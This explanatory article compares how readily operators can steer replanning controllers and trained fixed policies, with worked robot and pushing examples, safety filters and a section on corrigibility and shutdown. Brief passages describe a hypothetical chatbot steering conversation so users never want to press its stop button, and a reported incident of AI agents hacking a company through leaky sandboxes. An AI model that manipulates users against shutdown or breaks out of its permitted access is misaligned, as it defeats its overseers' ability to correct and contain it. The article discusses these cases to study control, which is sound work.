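# Whether replanning agents are easier for humans to steer than trained fixed policies

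## What the two kinds of agent are, and what it means to steer them

A replanning agent is a program or machine that works out a plan from its current situation, a written objective and written constraints, carries out the first part of the plan, and then plans again. A trained fixed policy gets its behavior from a training process that adjusts its parameters until it acts well, after which the parameters no longer change. Engineers use both kinds in robotics, process control, energy systems and autonomous driving, as Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues note in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Bertsekas traces the replanning method to the control theory and operations research of the 1960s and 1970s, when it also came into use in chemical plants.

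The operator, meaning the person who directs or corrects an agent while it is in use, will eventually want it to do something else. People disagree about which kind of agent an operator can correct more quickly, more precisely and with fewer surprises. One view is that the replanning agent is easier to correct because its objective is in a file that a person can edit. Another is that trained policies can respond to correction just as well if their training prepares them for it. A further concern is that a capable planner may be harder to correct, since its plan can include steps that get around the correction.

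### A robot and two corridors

Take a hospital robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. Two corridors lead there. The north corridor takes 60 seconds, and the robot usually meets two people in it. The south corridor takes 80 seconds and is empty.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, such as "at the junction, turn north". An objective is a function that scores outcomes. Here it might be the seconds of travel plus 5 points for each person the robot passes, where lower is better. Control engineers usually write the objective as a cost and minimize it, while machine-learning researchers usually write it as a reward and maximize it, but the two differ only in sign. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, for instance that the robot never exceeds walking pace. A world model is the part of the agent that predicts what an action will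 lead to. For example, it might predict that if the robot turns north, it will reach the ward in 60 seconds after passing two people. The northern plan scores 70 and the southern plan 80, so the robot goes north.

If cleaners close the north corridor, someone can give a replanning agent a constraint that no plan may enter it. The next time the agent plans, it rules out every northern plan and chooses the southern plan, the best one left. A trained fixed policy that learned to turn north at the junction will keep turning north unless its sensors detect some sign of the closure and its training included closures.

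### The replanning loop and its five editable parts

A replanning agent repeats the same few steps for as long as it runs:

1. Measure the current state, such as the robot's position and speed.
2. Use the world model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead over the next H steps. H is the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the planner looks.
3. Rule out the sequences that break a constraint, score the others by the objective, and keep the best.
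4. Carry out the first action of that sequence and discard the rest.
5. Go back to the first step with the new state.

Discarding most of each plan lets the agent cope with a slightly wrong world model, because each round starts from a fresh measurement instead of the last prediction.

Control engineers call this method model-predictive control (MPC) when the planning step is an explicit optimization problem. In a slightly simplified notation, the problem is:

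$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} c(x_k,u_k;\theta) \; + \; V(x_H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k), \quad g(x_k,u_k)\le b$$

Here x is the state and u is the action. The function c gives the cost of each step, and the weights θ set how much each kind of cost counts. The function f is the world model, g measures the quantities the constraints restrict, such as speed, and b holds their limits. The solver returns a sequence of actions, the agent applies the first, and the process repeats.

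The final value V(x_H) represents all the cost beyond the horizon. For the hospital robot, it could be the estimated time from the end of the plan to the ward. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) explains that if V were exactly the lowest achievable future cost, planning a single step ahead would give the same behavior as planning forever, provided no constraints apply past the horizon. In practice V is an estimate, and a longer horizon makes up for a poor estimate but takes more computation.

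An operator could therefore edit the weights θ, the limits b, the model f, the final value V and the horizon H. Most of these are ordinary settings in working robots. Nav2's *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller*, part of an open-source navigation package, simulates 1,000 randomly varied paths in each round by default. It scores them with weighted "critics" and blends them into one command, in which better-scoring paths count for more. On a modest processor it does this more than 50 times a second.

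| Part | What it sets | Default in the Nav2 controller |
|---|---|---|
| Weights θ | How much each kind of cost counts | One weight per critic, such as 5 for nearing the goal and 10 for keeping to the path |
| Limits b | What no plan may exceed | 0.5 m/s forward, 0.35 m/s in reverse |
| Model f | What each action will do | Two-wheeled drive; the alternatives are car-like steering and movement in any direction |
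| Final value V | Cost beyond the horizon | No exact counterpart; the goal critic does part of the job |
| Horizon H | How far ahead the planner looks | 56 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 2.8 seconds |

At top speed the robot covers 1.4 meters in 2.8 seconds. A controller that looks only this far ahead cannot compare two corridors, so Nav2 leaves that choice to a separate route planner. In a system without one, the controller can take account of the far end of the building only through V. If the estimate of V predates the closure, it would still rate the north corridor as the faster route, and the robot would drive up to the barrier.

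Constraints can make a planning problem infeasible, meaning that no plan satisfies all of them and the solver has none to return. This happens, for example, if the medicines must arrive within 70 seconds, but cleaners close the north corridor and the southern route takes 80 seconds. Reiter and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to penalize violations instead of forbidding them. If the penalty is high enough, the planner satisfies the constraint whenever possible and otherwise picks the plan that violates it least.

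### Trained fixed policies

Reinforcement learning, a common way to train a policy, works by trial and error. The agent acts, often in a simulator, while a program records the states, actions and resulting costs. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to lower the total cost. When the engineers stop the updates, they have what Reiter and colleagues call "a parameterized explicit function of the state", which takes a state and returns an action.

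The objective shaped those parameters, but the running program never reads it, so editing the objective does nothing until somebody retrains the policy. The operator can still change the behavior without touching the parameters if the inputs include a request, as a language model's input includes a written instruction. Reiter and colleagues list adaptability as "inherent" in MPC and as something that "needs retraining" in reinforcement learning, though they call the comparison simplified and allow for exceptions. They also note that evaluating a neural network takes a short and predictable time, whereas a solver for a nonlinear planning problem may not be guaranteed to finish in time.

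A small example from Bertsekas quantifies the difference. An object sits at position x, and the agent gives it a push u that moves it to x + 2u. The penalty at each step is x² + ru², where r is the weight on effort. When r is 0.5, the best policy is to push by −0.45 times the position. If the operator then raises r to 5 to get gentler pushes, a policy fixed at −0.45 behaves exactly as before, and by Bertsekas's formulas, its total penalty under the new objective is about 18% above the lowest possible. Another agent plans just one step ahead with the new r, using the old policy's total penalty, recalculated for the new r, as its final value. It pushes by −0.31 times the position, and its total penalty is within about 0.3% of the lowest possible. The example favors planning because the world model is perfect and the final value is up to date.

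That second agent contains a fixed policy, and many real systems also fall somewhere between a pure planner and a pure policy. For small problems, engineers can solve the MPC problem for every state in advance and store the answers, which turns a planner into a fixed rule. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches many moves ahead but judges the positions at the end of its search with a neural network trained beforehand. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (2026) describes a planner that takes its final value and final constraint from an existing policy. So knowing that an agent plans is not enough. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found that two well-known agents with learned world models adapted poorly when the reward changed in one part of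 their environment. An operator needs to know how much of the computation behind each action depends on what the operator has edited.

### Five measures of steering

Steering an agent means bringing its behavior closer to what the operator wants while the agent is in use. Five measures show how well steering works: how soon a correction takes effect, how much effort it requires, what side effects it has on other behavior, how well the operator can predict the result, and whether the agent leaves the correction in place.

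How soon an edit takes effect depends on how often the agent reads the edited part. According to Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough*, Nav2's default setup recomputes the route once a second, so a newly closed corridor should change the route within about a second. For a policy that needs retraining, the delay is at least as long as the training run. Frequent replanning can also cause problems. A post on the Open Robotics forum, *[Nav2] Feedback Required*, describes robots with two routes of nearly equal cost that stop, turn around, set off the other way, then replan and turn around again. Replanning less often would reduce this, but the robots would react more slowly to blocked passages.

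Effort covers what the operator has to do and know. To close a corridor, Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones* has the user open a copy of the map in an image editor and paint the area black. That is easy enough, but the user also has to know that the ban should normally go to both the route planner and the local controller. If only the controller gets it, the robot won't enter the corridor even though its route still runs through it. ISO's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) likewise covers what it takes to transfer control.

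Side effects are changes that the operator did not ask for. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) defines them geometrically for language models that rewrite texts. Each text is a point whose coordinates are its reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A request is an arrow from the original text to the desired one, and the steering error is the distance between the desired text and what the model produced. Error along the arrow is miscalibration, meaning too much or too little of what the user asked for, while error at right angles to it is a side effect. On a scale where 0 means that all the movement followed the request and 1 means that none did, Llama-3.3-70B had a median of 0.718, the best result among the Llama models. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) studies direct interventions on a language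 model's internal activity and measures, for each pair of behaviors, how strongly steering one shifts the other.

Setting a planner's weights can also have side effects. According to the Nav2 documentation, if the obstacle-avoidance weight is far too high relative to the path-following weight, a robot in open space may not go anywhere near an obstacle, because staying where it is scores better than making progress.

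An operator may find a correction easy to make but not know what it will do. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues show this in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, using a planner that has only two quantities to adjust. Adding one limit moves the best plan to a different corner of the permitted region and reverses the direction of one of the two adjustments. In a plant, that could mean an unwanted cut in the feed rate. An operator can plot two quantities on graph paper to see such a change, but industrial controllers often have more than 50 variables.

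The remaining measure is whether the agent is corrigible, meaning that it does not resist, evade or manipulate correction and shutdown. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) starts from a fuller definition by Soares and colleagues (2015), in which a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and any new agents it creates. An agent might not be corrigible because it is usually more likely to achieve a long-term objective if it keeps pursuing it.

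Carey and Everitt turn this into three conditions for shutdown. The agent must shut down whenever the person asks. It must ensure that the person asks whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, given the person's information. And stopping it must not leave the person worse off on average than a neutral baseline, so that the agent cannot escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. They prove that an agent that meets all three conditions is not harmful in expectation. The conditions apply to both replanning agents and trained policies because they concern behavior, not internal design.

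An agent can do well on delay, effort, side effects and foresight and still be hard to steer if it influences whether the user wants to intervene. Carey and Everitt's running example is a future chatbot trained to maximize the time people spend talking to it. Its stop button might work instantly, take one click, affect nothing else and do exactly what the user expects, but the chatbot can shape the conversation so that the user never wants to press it.

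## The case that replanning agents are easier to steer

The best-known advocate of this view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, was chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs. He argues that people will control AI systems best if the systems plan toward an explicit objective when they act, an approach he calls "objective-driven AI". John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed getting similar control over ordinarily trained systems by finding a planner inside them and giving it a new target.

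### LeCun's objective-driven AI

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sketched an agent made of six modules. Five of them run the replanning loop: perception estimates the current state, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, an actor proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts where they lead, and a cost module scores the results. The sixth, the configurator, sets up the others for the task at hand. LeCun describes this loop as model-predictive control with a learned world model and a partly learned cost:

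$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

The IC terms are intrinsic costs that engineers hard-wire, such as damage to the robot or a low battery. The TC terms are trained estimates of future intrinsic costs, so they serve the same purpose as the final value V. The configurator sets the weights u and v so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times.

LeCun prefers giving an agent an objective to programming its behavior, because unexpected conditions can make a preset behavior useless, while an agent with an objective can look for another way to meet it. An objective is also simpler to engineer, because nobody has to design the whole behavior. In 2022 LeCun made this comparison with hand-written programs. LeCun made the comparison with trained models in a Harvard lecture. In the slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun calls for systems that are controllable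 and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning", which means further training of a finished model on examples of the desired behavior.

The Harvard slides divide the cost function into a task objective, which measures how far the plan ends from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which are fixed safety terms applied to every predicted state, including the last. For a trip from New York University to Paris, one level of the planner would choose between a taxi and a train to the airport, and a lower level would work out how to get down to the street. Guardrails would apply at both levels.

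LeCun contrasted this with language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right only about 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and can't be repaired later in the answer, but the second assumption fails for a model that checks and revises its work. LeCun's position has also softened. In 2024 the slides described such models as "not controllable", but *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a news report from Seoul, reports him as saying that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers.

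The operator's role is less clear in LeCun's design. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost closed to both learning and "external modifications", so that the agent's behavior cannot drift. The operator would therefore have to steer through the task objective and the weights, which the configurator controls. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to build and train the configurator among the parts still to be worked out. If a hard-wired guardrail is wrong, the operator cannot correct it during use. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that nobody yet knows how to write an intrinsic cost that makes such an agent safe.

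LeCun has kept to the main claim in 2026. At Brown University in April, he complained that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and called this "a very bad way to produce an action", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he compares future AI systems to research assistants who may be cleverer than the scientist in charge, and says "we will still be their boss."

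A remark LeCun made in October fits the claim less well. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents with AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed poor oversight and leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and added, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." If he is right, the agents followed their instructions and still did something nobody wanted. An editable objective would have prevented the break-in only if someone had also thought to rule it out.

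Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, also wants to separate prediction from action, but he puts the safeguard in the predictor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a predictor that has no goals of its own and whose training is meant to guarantee honesty. Developers could then build an agent on top of it with similar guarantees. Bengio said that earlier presentations had put too much weight on the predictor not being an agent. The predictor's honesty matters to an operator because a planner's forecast is only useful for checking a plan if the forecast is true.

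### Why a separate objective should help

The argument is that a replanning agent is easier to steer because it stores facts separately from preferences. The hospital robot's world model contains the fact that the south corridor takes 80 seconds, which is true whatever anyone wants the robot to do. Its objective contains the preferences for speed and empty corridors. Someone can change those preferences without damaging the facts, and the robot can act on the change without new experience. A trained fixed policy merges facts and preferences into one set of parameters, and no single parameter represents "avoid people". LeCun and Manyika discuss the same advantage, which is that with a world model, one can specify a desired state and let an optimization procedure find the actions that reach it, even in a situation the agent has never faced.

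It follows that a correction takes effect in the next plan, provided that everything the planner uses to compare plans is up to date.

The agent also makes its plan before acting on it, so an operator who can see the predicted route on a map can reject it before the robot leaves the pharmacy. This is harder in LeCun's design, because the world model predicts in an abstract representation that leaves out whatever it cannot forecast. Each prediction is a list of numbers that operators cannot read directly. Developers would need another component to turn it into a picture or a sentence, and that component could make mistakes.

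Finally, constraints and guardrails apply even in situations unlike any in training, because they test the states that the agent predicts. A rule that no plan may enter the north corridor still applies when a robot starts from the laundry for the first time. However, the protection is only as good as the predictions. A speed limit near wet floors does nothing if the world model cannot tell that a floor is wet.

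LeCun's guardrails are also terms in a cost that the planner minimizes, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh them. The hospital robot scores the north corridor at 70 and the south at 80. If a guardrail adds 5 points for entering a closed corridor, the northern score rises to 75 and the robot still goes north. It switches to the south corridor only if the guardrail adds more than 10 points. A hard constraint can't be outweighed, but it can leave the planner with no feasible plan.

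### Three edits with the same first result

A small calculation shows both how quickly an edit works and what it asks of the operator. An object is at position x = 0, and the agent should bring it to the goal g = 10. A push u moves the object to x + u. The agent plans one step ahead and chooses the push that minimizes

$$(x+u-g)^2 + r\,u^2$$

The first term penalizes the remaining distance and the second penalizes effort, with r = 1. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

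$$u=\frac{g-x}{1+r}$$

so the first push is 10/2 = 5. Suppose the operator thinks this is too strong and wants a push of 2. There are at least three ways to get it: cap the push at 2, move the goal to 4, or raise the effort weight r to 4. Each works on the very next push.

| Edit | First push | Second push | Position after five pushes | Position it approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.5 | 9.69 | 10 |
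| Cap: u ≤ 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Goal: g = 4 | 2 | 1 | 3.88 | 4 |
| Effort weight: r = 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 6.72 | 10 |

The right edit depends on why the operator objected. The cap is right if the object is fragile but still has to reach 10. Moving the goal is right if there is a wall just past 4, and raising r is right if energy has become expensive and the operator can wait. A display of the next push would show 2 for each of these edits, so an operator who checks only that number would approve all of them. A display of the next two pushes would show the difference.

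The differences grow when the situation changes. If someone puts the object down at x = 20, the agent has to push it backward. With r = 4 it pushes by −2, as gently as before. With the goal at 4 it pushes by −8. With the cap it pushes by −5, which is allowed because −5 is less than 2. The planner applied the cap correctly, but this push would surprise an operator who meant "never push hard in either direction" and who should have capped the size of the push instead.

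A trained fixed policy that had learned the original rule, u = 5 − x/2, would not respond to changes in g or r. An engineer could still cap it by reducing any push above 2 to 2 before it reaches the motor, and in this example it would then behave exactly like the capped planner. So a simple limit on single actions does not need a planner. The planner has the advantage when a limit concerns where several actions lead, as when a push that is harmless at the time makes a collision two steps later unavoidable.

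### Goals and habits in animals

Psychologists studied whether behavior follows a changed objective long before engineers could test learned planners. Their standard method is outcome devaluation. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Then, while the rat has no access to the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat it and then injecting lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the rat can press the lever again but receives no food for doing so.

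Because the food is withheld, the rat cannot learn during the test that pressing now leads to something bad. If it presses less, it must have combined what it already knew about the lever producing this food with what it already knew about no longer wanting it. Adams and Dickinson found this drop in 1981, and a year later Adams reported that it depended on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after the devaluation, while rats that had earned 500 went on pressing about as much as rats whose food was still good. Psychologists call the first kind of behavior goal-directed and the second habitual.

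Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained the change with two ways of computing an action's value. One is a tree search, which works through the action's likely consequences and adds up their current values. The other is a cache, which stores a number for each action, learned from past rewards. A cached number is quick to look up, but it doesn't record which outcome made the action worthwhile, so when that outcome's value changes, the number stays the same until the animal has new experience.

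In their account, the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain at the time. Early in training, the cache is based on too little experience, so the brain uses the search. After long training, the cache becomes reliable, while the search still has errors from the approximations needed to get through a long chain of steps. The search has fewer steps to work through for actions close to the food, such as going to the food tray, which also explains why these actions can stay sensitive to devaluation when lever-pressing no longer is.

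These experiments support the argument for planning by showing that the same behavior, pressing a lever, can respond to a changed goal or ignore it, depending on how the animal computes it. They also complicate the argument, because an agent capable of both planning and habit can shift from the first to the second with practice. LeCun's design includes this shift. Because planning occupies the agent's only world model, LeCun proposes training a policy module to copy the planner's actions until the agent can perform the skill without planning. Like the heavily trained rats, that module would fail a devaluation test. If an operator changed the cost, the planner would change its behavior, but the module would continue to produce the old actions.

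### Changing a robot's objective while it runs

*Predictive Sampling*, a 2022 paper by Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, then at DeepMind, showed that a person could edit the objective of a fairly complicated simulated robot and watch its behavior change within moments. The paper's software, MuJoCo MPC, runs a planner inside the MuJoCo physics simulator and has sliders for the objective's weights and the task settings. Its simplest planner keeps a current plan, simulates random variations of it, and adopts the one that scores best on the objective. Moving a slider changes the robot's movement from the next plan on.

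Sliders help only users who know which one to move. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023), the user instead describes a movement in ordinary words, a language model turns the description into reward terms and weights, and the planner, MuJoCo MPC, finds the actions. The method succeeded on 90% of 17 tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated manipulator, compared with 50% for a system in which the language model wrote programs that called ready-made skills.

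The user could then correct the robot by describing what was wrong, without learning the cost function. But if the user says "more gently", the language model still has to choose between the options in the pushing example, which were a cap, a nearer goal and a higher effort weight, and the user may not find out which it chose. The 90% figure measures how often the robot managed a task, not how many corrections a person needed or what else each correction changed.

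Both projects relied on a hand-written simulator. Researchers have since tried to learn the world model from video. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the summary of V-JEPA 2, a system that LeCun's group at Meta published in June 2025. The group trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of actions. They ran it on robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no data. Given a picture of the desired result, the system planned how to pick up and place objects, with no reward and no training for the task.

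An operator can therefore give such a robot a new goal by showing it a new picture. A picture is easy to supply, but it also shows the lighting, the background and the position of everything else on the table, without indicating which of these matter to the operator. Picking and placing is also a modest task, and LeCun still describes robots that can do tasks they weren't trained for as something for the future. In 2026 AMI Labs raised over $1 billion to develop world models.

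### Retargeting a search inside a trained network

All of these systems have a planner because somebody built one. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, considered the case in which nobody did. Training might produce a network that contains a general-purpose search, a process that can look for ways to reach many different goals. The parameters would be fixed, yet the network would work out plans while it ran. Wentworth proposed to "Just Retarget the Search" in three steps:

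1. Find the network's internal concept of what people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

The proposal needs much better interpretability tools (methods for reading what goes on inside a network) than Wentworth had in 2022. It also assumes that the network has formed a concept close enough to the intended target and that its search accepts new targets. If both assumptions hold, Wentworth argues, people no longer have to worry that training has given the system a different goal from the one they meant, because they set the goal directly. They still have to pick the right goal. Wentworth would not want to try the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

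Readers of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubted the second assumption. One pointed to A*, a standard method for finding routes. A* saves time by estimating how far each position is from the goal, so anyone who changes the goal must change the estimate too. The hospital robot had the same problem when its final value dated from before the corridor closed. Wentworth replied that a system can generate such estimates automatically. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance between any two points.

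Another reader gave the chess program Stockfish as a harder example. Its search could in principle pursue any goal, such as having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. But the knowledge that makes Stockfish strong, including its tables of solved endgames, is about winning. Given a new goal, it would have to replace most of that knowledge or do without it. The reader expected training to favor such specialized methods because they are so much faster than general ones.

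The first critic also thought that a network with limited computing power might compare only a few plans. Its behavior would then depend mostly on how it generated those plans. If the target changed, the network would only pick the best of the plans it had generated for the old one. This is also relevant to LeCun's design, in which a trained policy module can supply the planner's first proposal.

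Wentworth's main evidence that a retargetable search can exist is the human mind. He listed jobs that one colleague had done over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad before Christmas. Nobody could have had a ready-made routine for all of them. But he conceded that "most people mostly just operate out of cache" and use the search only occasionally. If a trained network worked the same way, giving it a new target would change its occasional deliberate plans but not its routine behavior.

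## The case that trained policies can be steered as well

LeCun and Wentworth both want to give people control by letting them set a planner's objective. The opposing view is that an operator only needs an agent that takes corrections as input. Such an agent can respond at once to the kinds of correction its designers prepared it for, whether it works out a plan or looks up a stored answer. Somebody has to rebuild or retrain it to handle any other kind.

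### A planner stored as a table

In explicit MPC, control engineers store a planner's answers in a table. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad et al., 2002) presents an algorithm that builds an exact table when the world model is linear, the cost is quadratic and the limits on states and actions are linear. Each of the planner's answers then follows one of a finite number of linear rules, depending on which limits restrict the plan.

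The pushing example gives a very small table. With an effort weight of r = 1 and a cap of 2 on the push u, the planner's answer for an object at x and a goal g is

$$u=\begin{cases}2 & \text{if } g-x\ge 4\\[2pt] \dfrac{g-x}{2} & \text{if } g-x<4\end{cases}$$

A program that stores these two lines pushes exactly as the planner would from every position, without needing a solver. It also responds to a new goal on the next push, because g is one of its inputs. *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking* (2024) derives stored rules of this kind, which take the current state and the desired target as inputs, for a more general controller.

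The table doesn't respond to changes in anything its designers treated as fixed. If the operator raises the cap from 2 to 3, the table still gives a push of 2. MathWorks' *Design Workflow for Explicit MPC*, a guide to a commercial control toolbox, lists the permitted inputs as the state, the targets and any measured disturbances. Engineers have to fix the weights, limits, horizons and world model before they generate the table. According to MathWorks' *Tune Weights at Run Time*, changing a weight requires completely revising the stored rules, whereas the ordinary planner accepts new weights while it runs.

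Designers could make the cap an input too, since "push by the cap" is still a linear rule. The effort weight r is harder to add because it appears in the denominator of the planner's answer, (g − x)/(1 + r), so no finite set of linear rules reproduces that answer exactly. Adding limits also adds rules, and MathWorks' *Explicit MPC* warns that the memory needed can make the method unusable for medium to large problems.

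Within its range, a table is as easy to steer as the planner it came from, so planning during use helps only with changes that the table's designers did not provide for.

### A copied policy and its settings

When a table would be too large, engineers can train a neural network to imitate the planner. The policy u = 5 − 0.5x is such a copy, made with g = 10 and r = 1. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) explains that engineers have to regenerate the training data and retrain the network from scratch to change either setting. *Parameter-Adaptive Approximate MPC* (Hose, Gräfe and Trimpe, 2024) estimates that this can take days for each adjustment, because the data may include millions of solved planning problems.

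Hose and colleagues avoid the retraining with a second network, which learns how the planner's action would change if a setting changed slightly. The controller adds the two outputs:

$$u(x,\theta)=\pi(x)+\nabla\pi(x)\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Here π is the copied policy, ∇π is the second network, θ holds the new settings and θ₀ holds the settings used in training. In the pushing example, with the object at 0, the second network would learn that the push rises by 0.5 for each unit added to g and falls by 2.5 for each unit added to r.

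| New setting | Planner's first push | Copy's first push |
|---|---|---|
| g = 4 | 2 | 2 |
| r = 1.2 | 4.55 | 4.5 |
| r = 2 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| r = 4 | 2 | −2.5 |

The copy handles a new goal perfectly because the planner's push depends linearly on the goal. It handles a small change in the effort weight well, but at r = 4 it pushes the object away from the goal. Accordingly, Hose and colleagues prove stability only for settings close to those used in training.

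They tested the method on two real carts, each of which had to swing up a pole and balance it. The same pair of networks worked on both carts, while the copied policy alone failed on both. The test varied the carts' physical parameters. The formula also applies to weights in the objective, but the experiment does not show how much an operator could change them.

### Output filters

An operator can limit a policy's actions without changing the policy. Capping the copied policy's pushes at 2, which engineers call clipping, was enough to match the capped planner because the limit applies to each push separately.

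Clipping may not be enough when the limit concerns a later state. Suppose the object now keeps moving after a push. Each push changes its speed by −1, 0 or 1, the object then moves by its new speed, and there is a wall just past position 10. From position 1 at speed 3, a push of 1 raises the speed to 4 and takes the object to 5. The push is small and the wall is still far away, but the object can no longer stop in time, because even if every later push is −1, it moves to 8, 10 and then 11.

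Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe several kinds of safety filter that deal with this problem. One kind uses a formula for the states from which the agent can always stay within the limit. In the example, an object moving at speed v needs another v(v − 1)/2 units to stop, so it is safe as long as

$$x+\frac{v(v-1)}{2}\le 10$$

The filter applies this test to the state each push would lead to. The push of 1 fails because 5 + 6 is 11, so the filter reduces it to 0, which passes. The filter needs to check only one step ahead because the formula already accounts for the later steps.

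Such formulas are hard to find for complicated machines. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) introduced the predictive safety filter, which searches for a backup plan instead. If the agent could take the policy's action and still reach a known safe region without breaking a limit, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it changes the action as little as possible. A policy with this filter can obey limits on later states, but only because a small planner runs beside it.

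The operator may also want to change the limit during use. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) built a filter that takes an image of the situation to avoid. They trained it inside a learned world model, treating any image from the training data as a possible situation to avoid. In simulation, its fallback policy kept a car out of the forbidden area from 92.4% of 250 starting points where this was possible, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained for one fixed area, so the added flexibility did not reduce safety in this test.

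They also tested the filter on a robot arm that swept small objects across a table. When the user's picture showed a forbidden region between two of the regions used to train three fixed filters, only the adjustable filter detected the danger. The method assumes that the user's picture resembles the world model's training images.

Filters can have side effects on a trained policy. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) found in experiments that a filter that pushed a robot away from unsafe states often put it in situations its policy had not learned to handle. With a filter that only slowed the robot along its chosen path, the task success rate in simulation was 51% higher. A planner would recover from such a push more easily, since it makes a new plan from wherever it ends up.

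### Goals and weights as inputs

Designers can also train a policy from the start to accept different goals. This is called a goal-conditioned policy. In the pushing example, the policy would take both x and g as inputs and learn u = (g − x)/2. If a run was meant to reach 10 but ended at 7, the training program can relabel it as a successful example of reaching 7, so the policy can learn from failed runs too. The preference weight r can also be an input. If training includes many values of r, the policy can learn to push more gently when r is higher.

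*Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (Castillo, Pryor and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical example from a medical device, a network trained to copy a planner that doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the planner balances the distance from the target glucose level, the risk of low glucose and the amount of insulin. Two of its weights change with conditions such as how much insulin is still active in the body and how fast glucose is rising. The network receives these quantities as inputs, so it follows the changing weights without retraining. Castillo and colleagues note that the same approach works for changing constraints and world models.

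The network learned from data from 4.5 million simulated days, and regulators cleared it for clinical testing. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports a pilot trial in which participants spent 86.1% of the time in the target glucose range with a neural-network controller and 87.5% with the planner. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a later, much smaller network whose small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's in 99% of cases.

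These results show that a trained policy can closely follow a planner whose weights vary. However, a formula sets the weights in this system, as it did throughout the network's training. The trials don't show what the network would do if a doctor chose a weight the formula never produces.

### Successor features

Successor features let an agent re-score stored behavior under new preferences. The designer first chooses features, which are things worth counting, such as seconds of travel and people passed. The agent then learns how much of each feature to expect if it takes action a in state s and follows policy π afterward:

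$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,s,a,\pi\Big],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w$$

The vector φ holds the features at one step, and the discount γ makes later steps count for less. The vector w holds the operator's weights, and Q is the resulting score. Because ψ does not depend on w, the agent can score its behavior under new weights with a single multiplication.

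For the hospital robot, with no discount, the stored counts are 60 seconds and 2 people for the north corridor, and 80 seconds and 0 people for the south. If the operator raises the penalty per person from 5 to 15, the north corridor's total penalty rises from 70 to 90, while the south's stays at 80. The robot goes south the next time it reaches the junction, without planning or retraining. Such an agent would pass the devaluation test that heavily trained rats fail, because it stores the outcomes of its actions.

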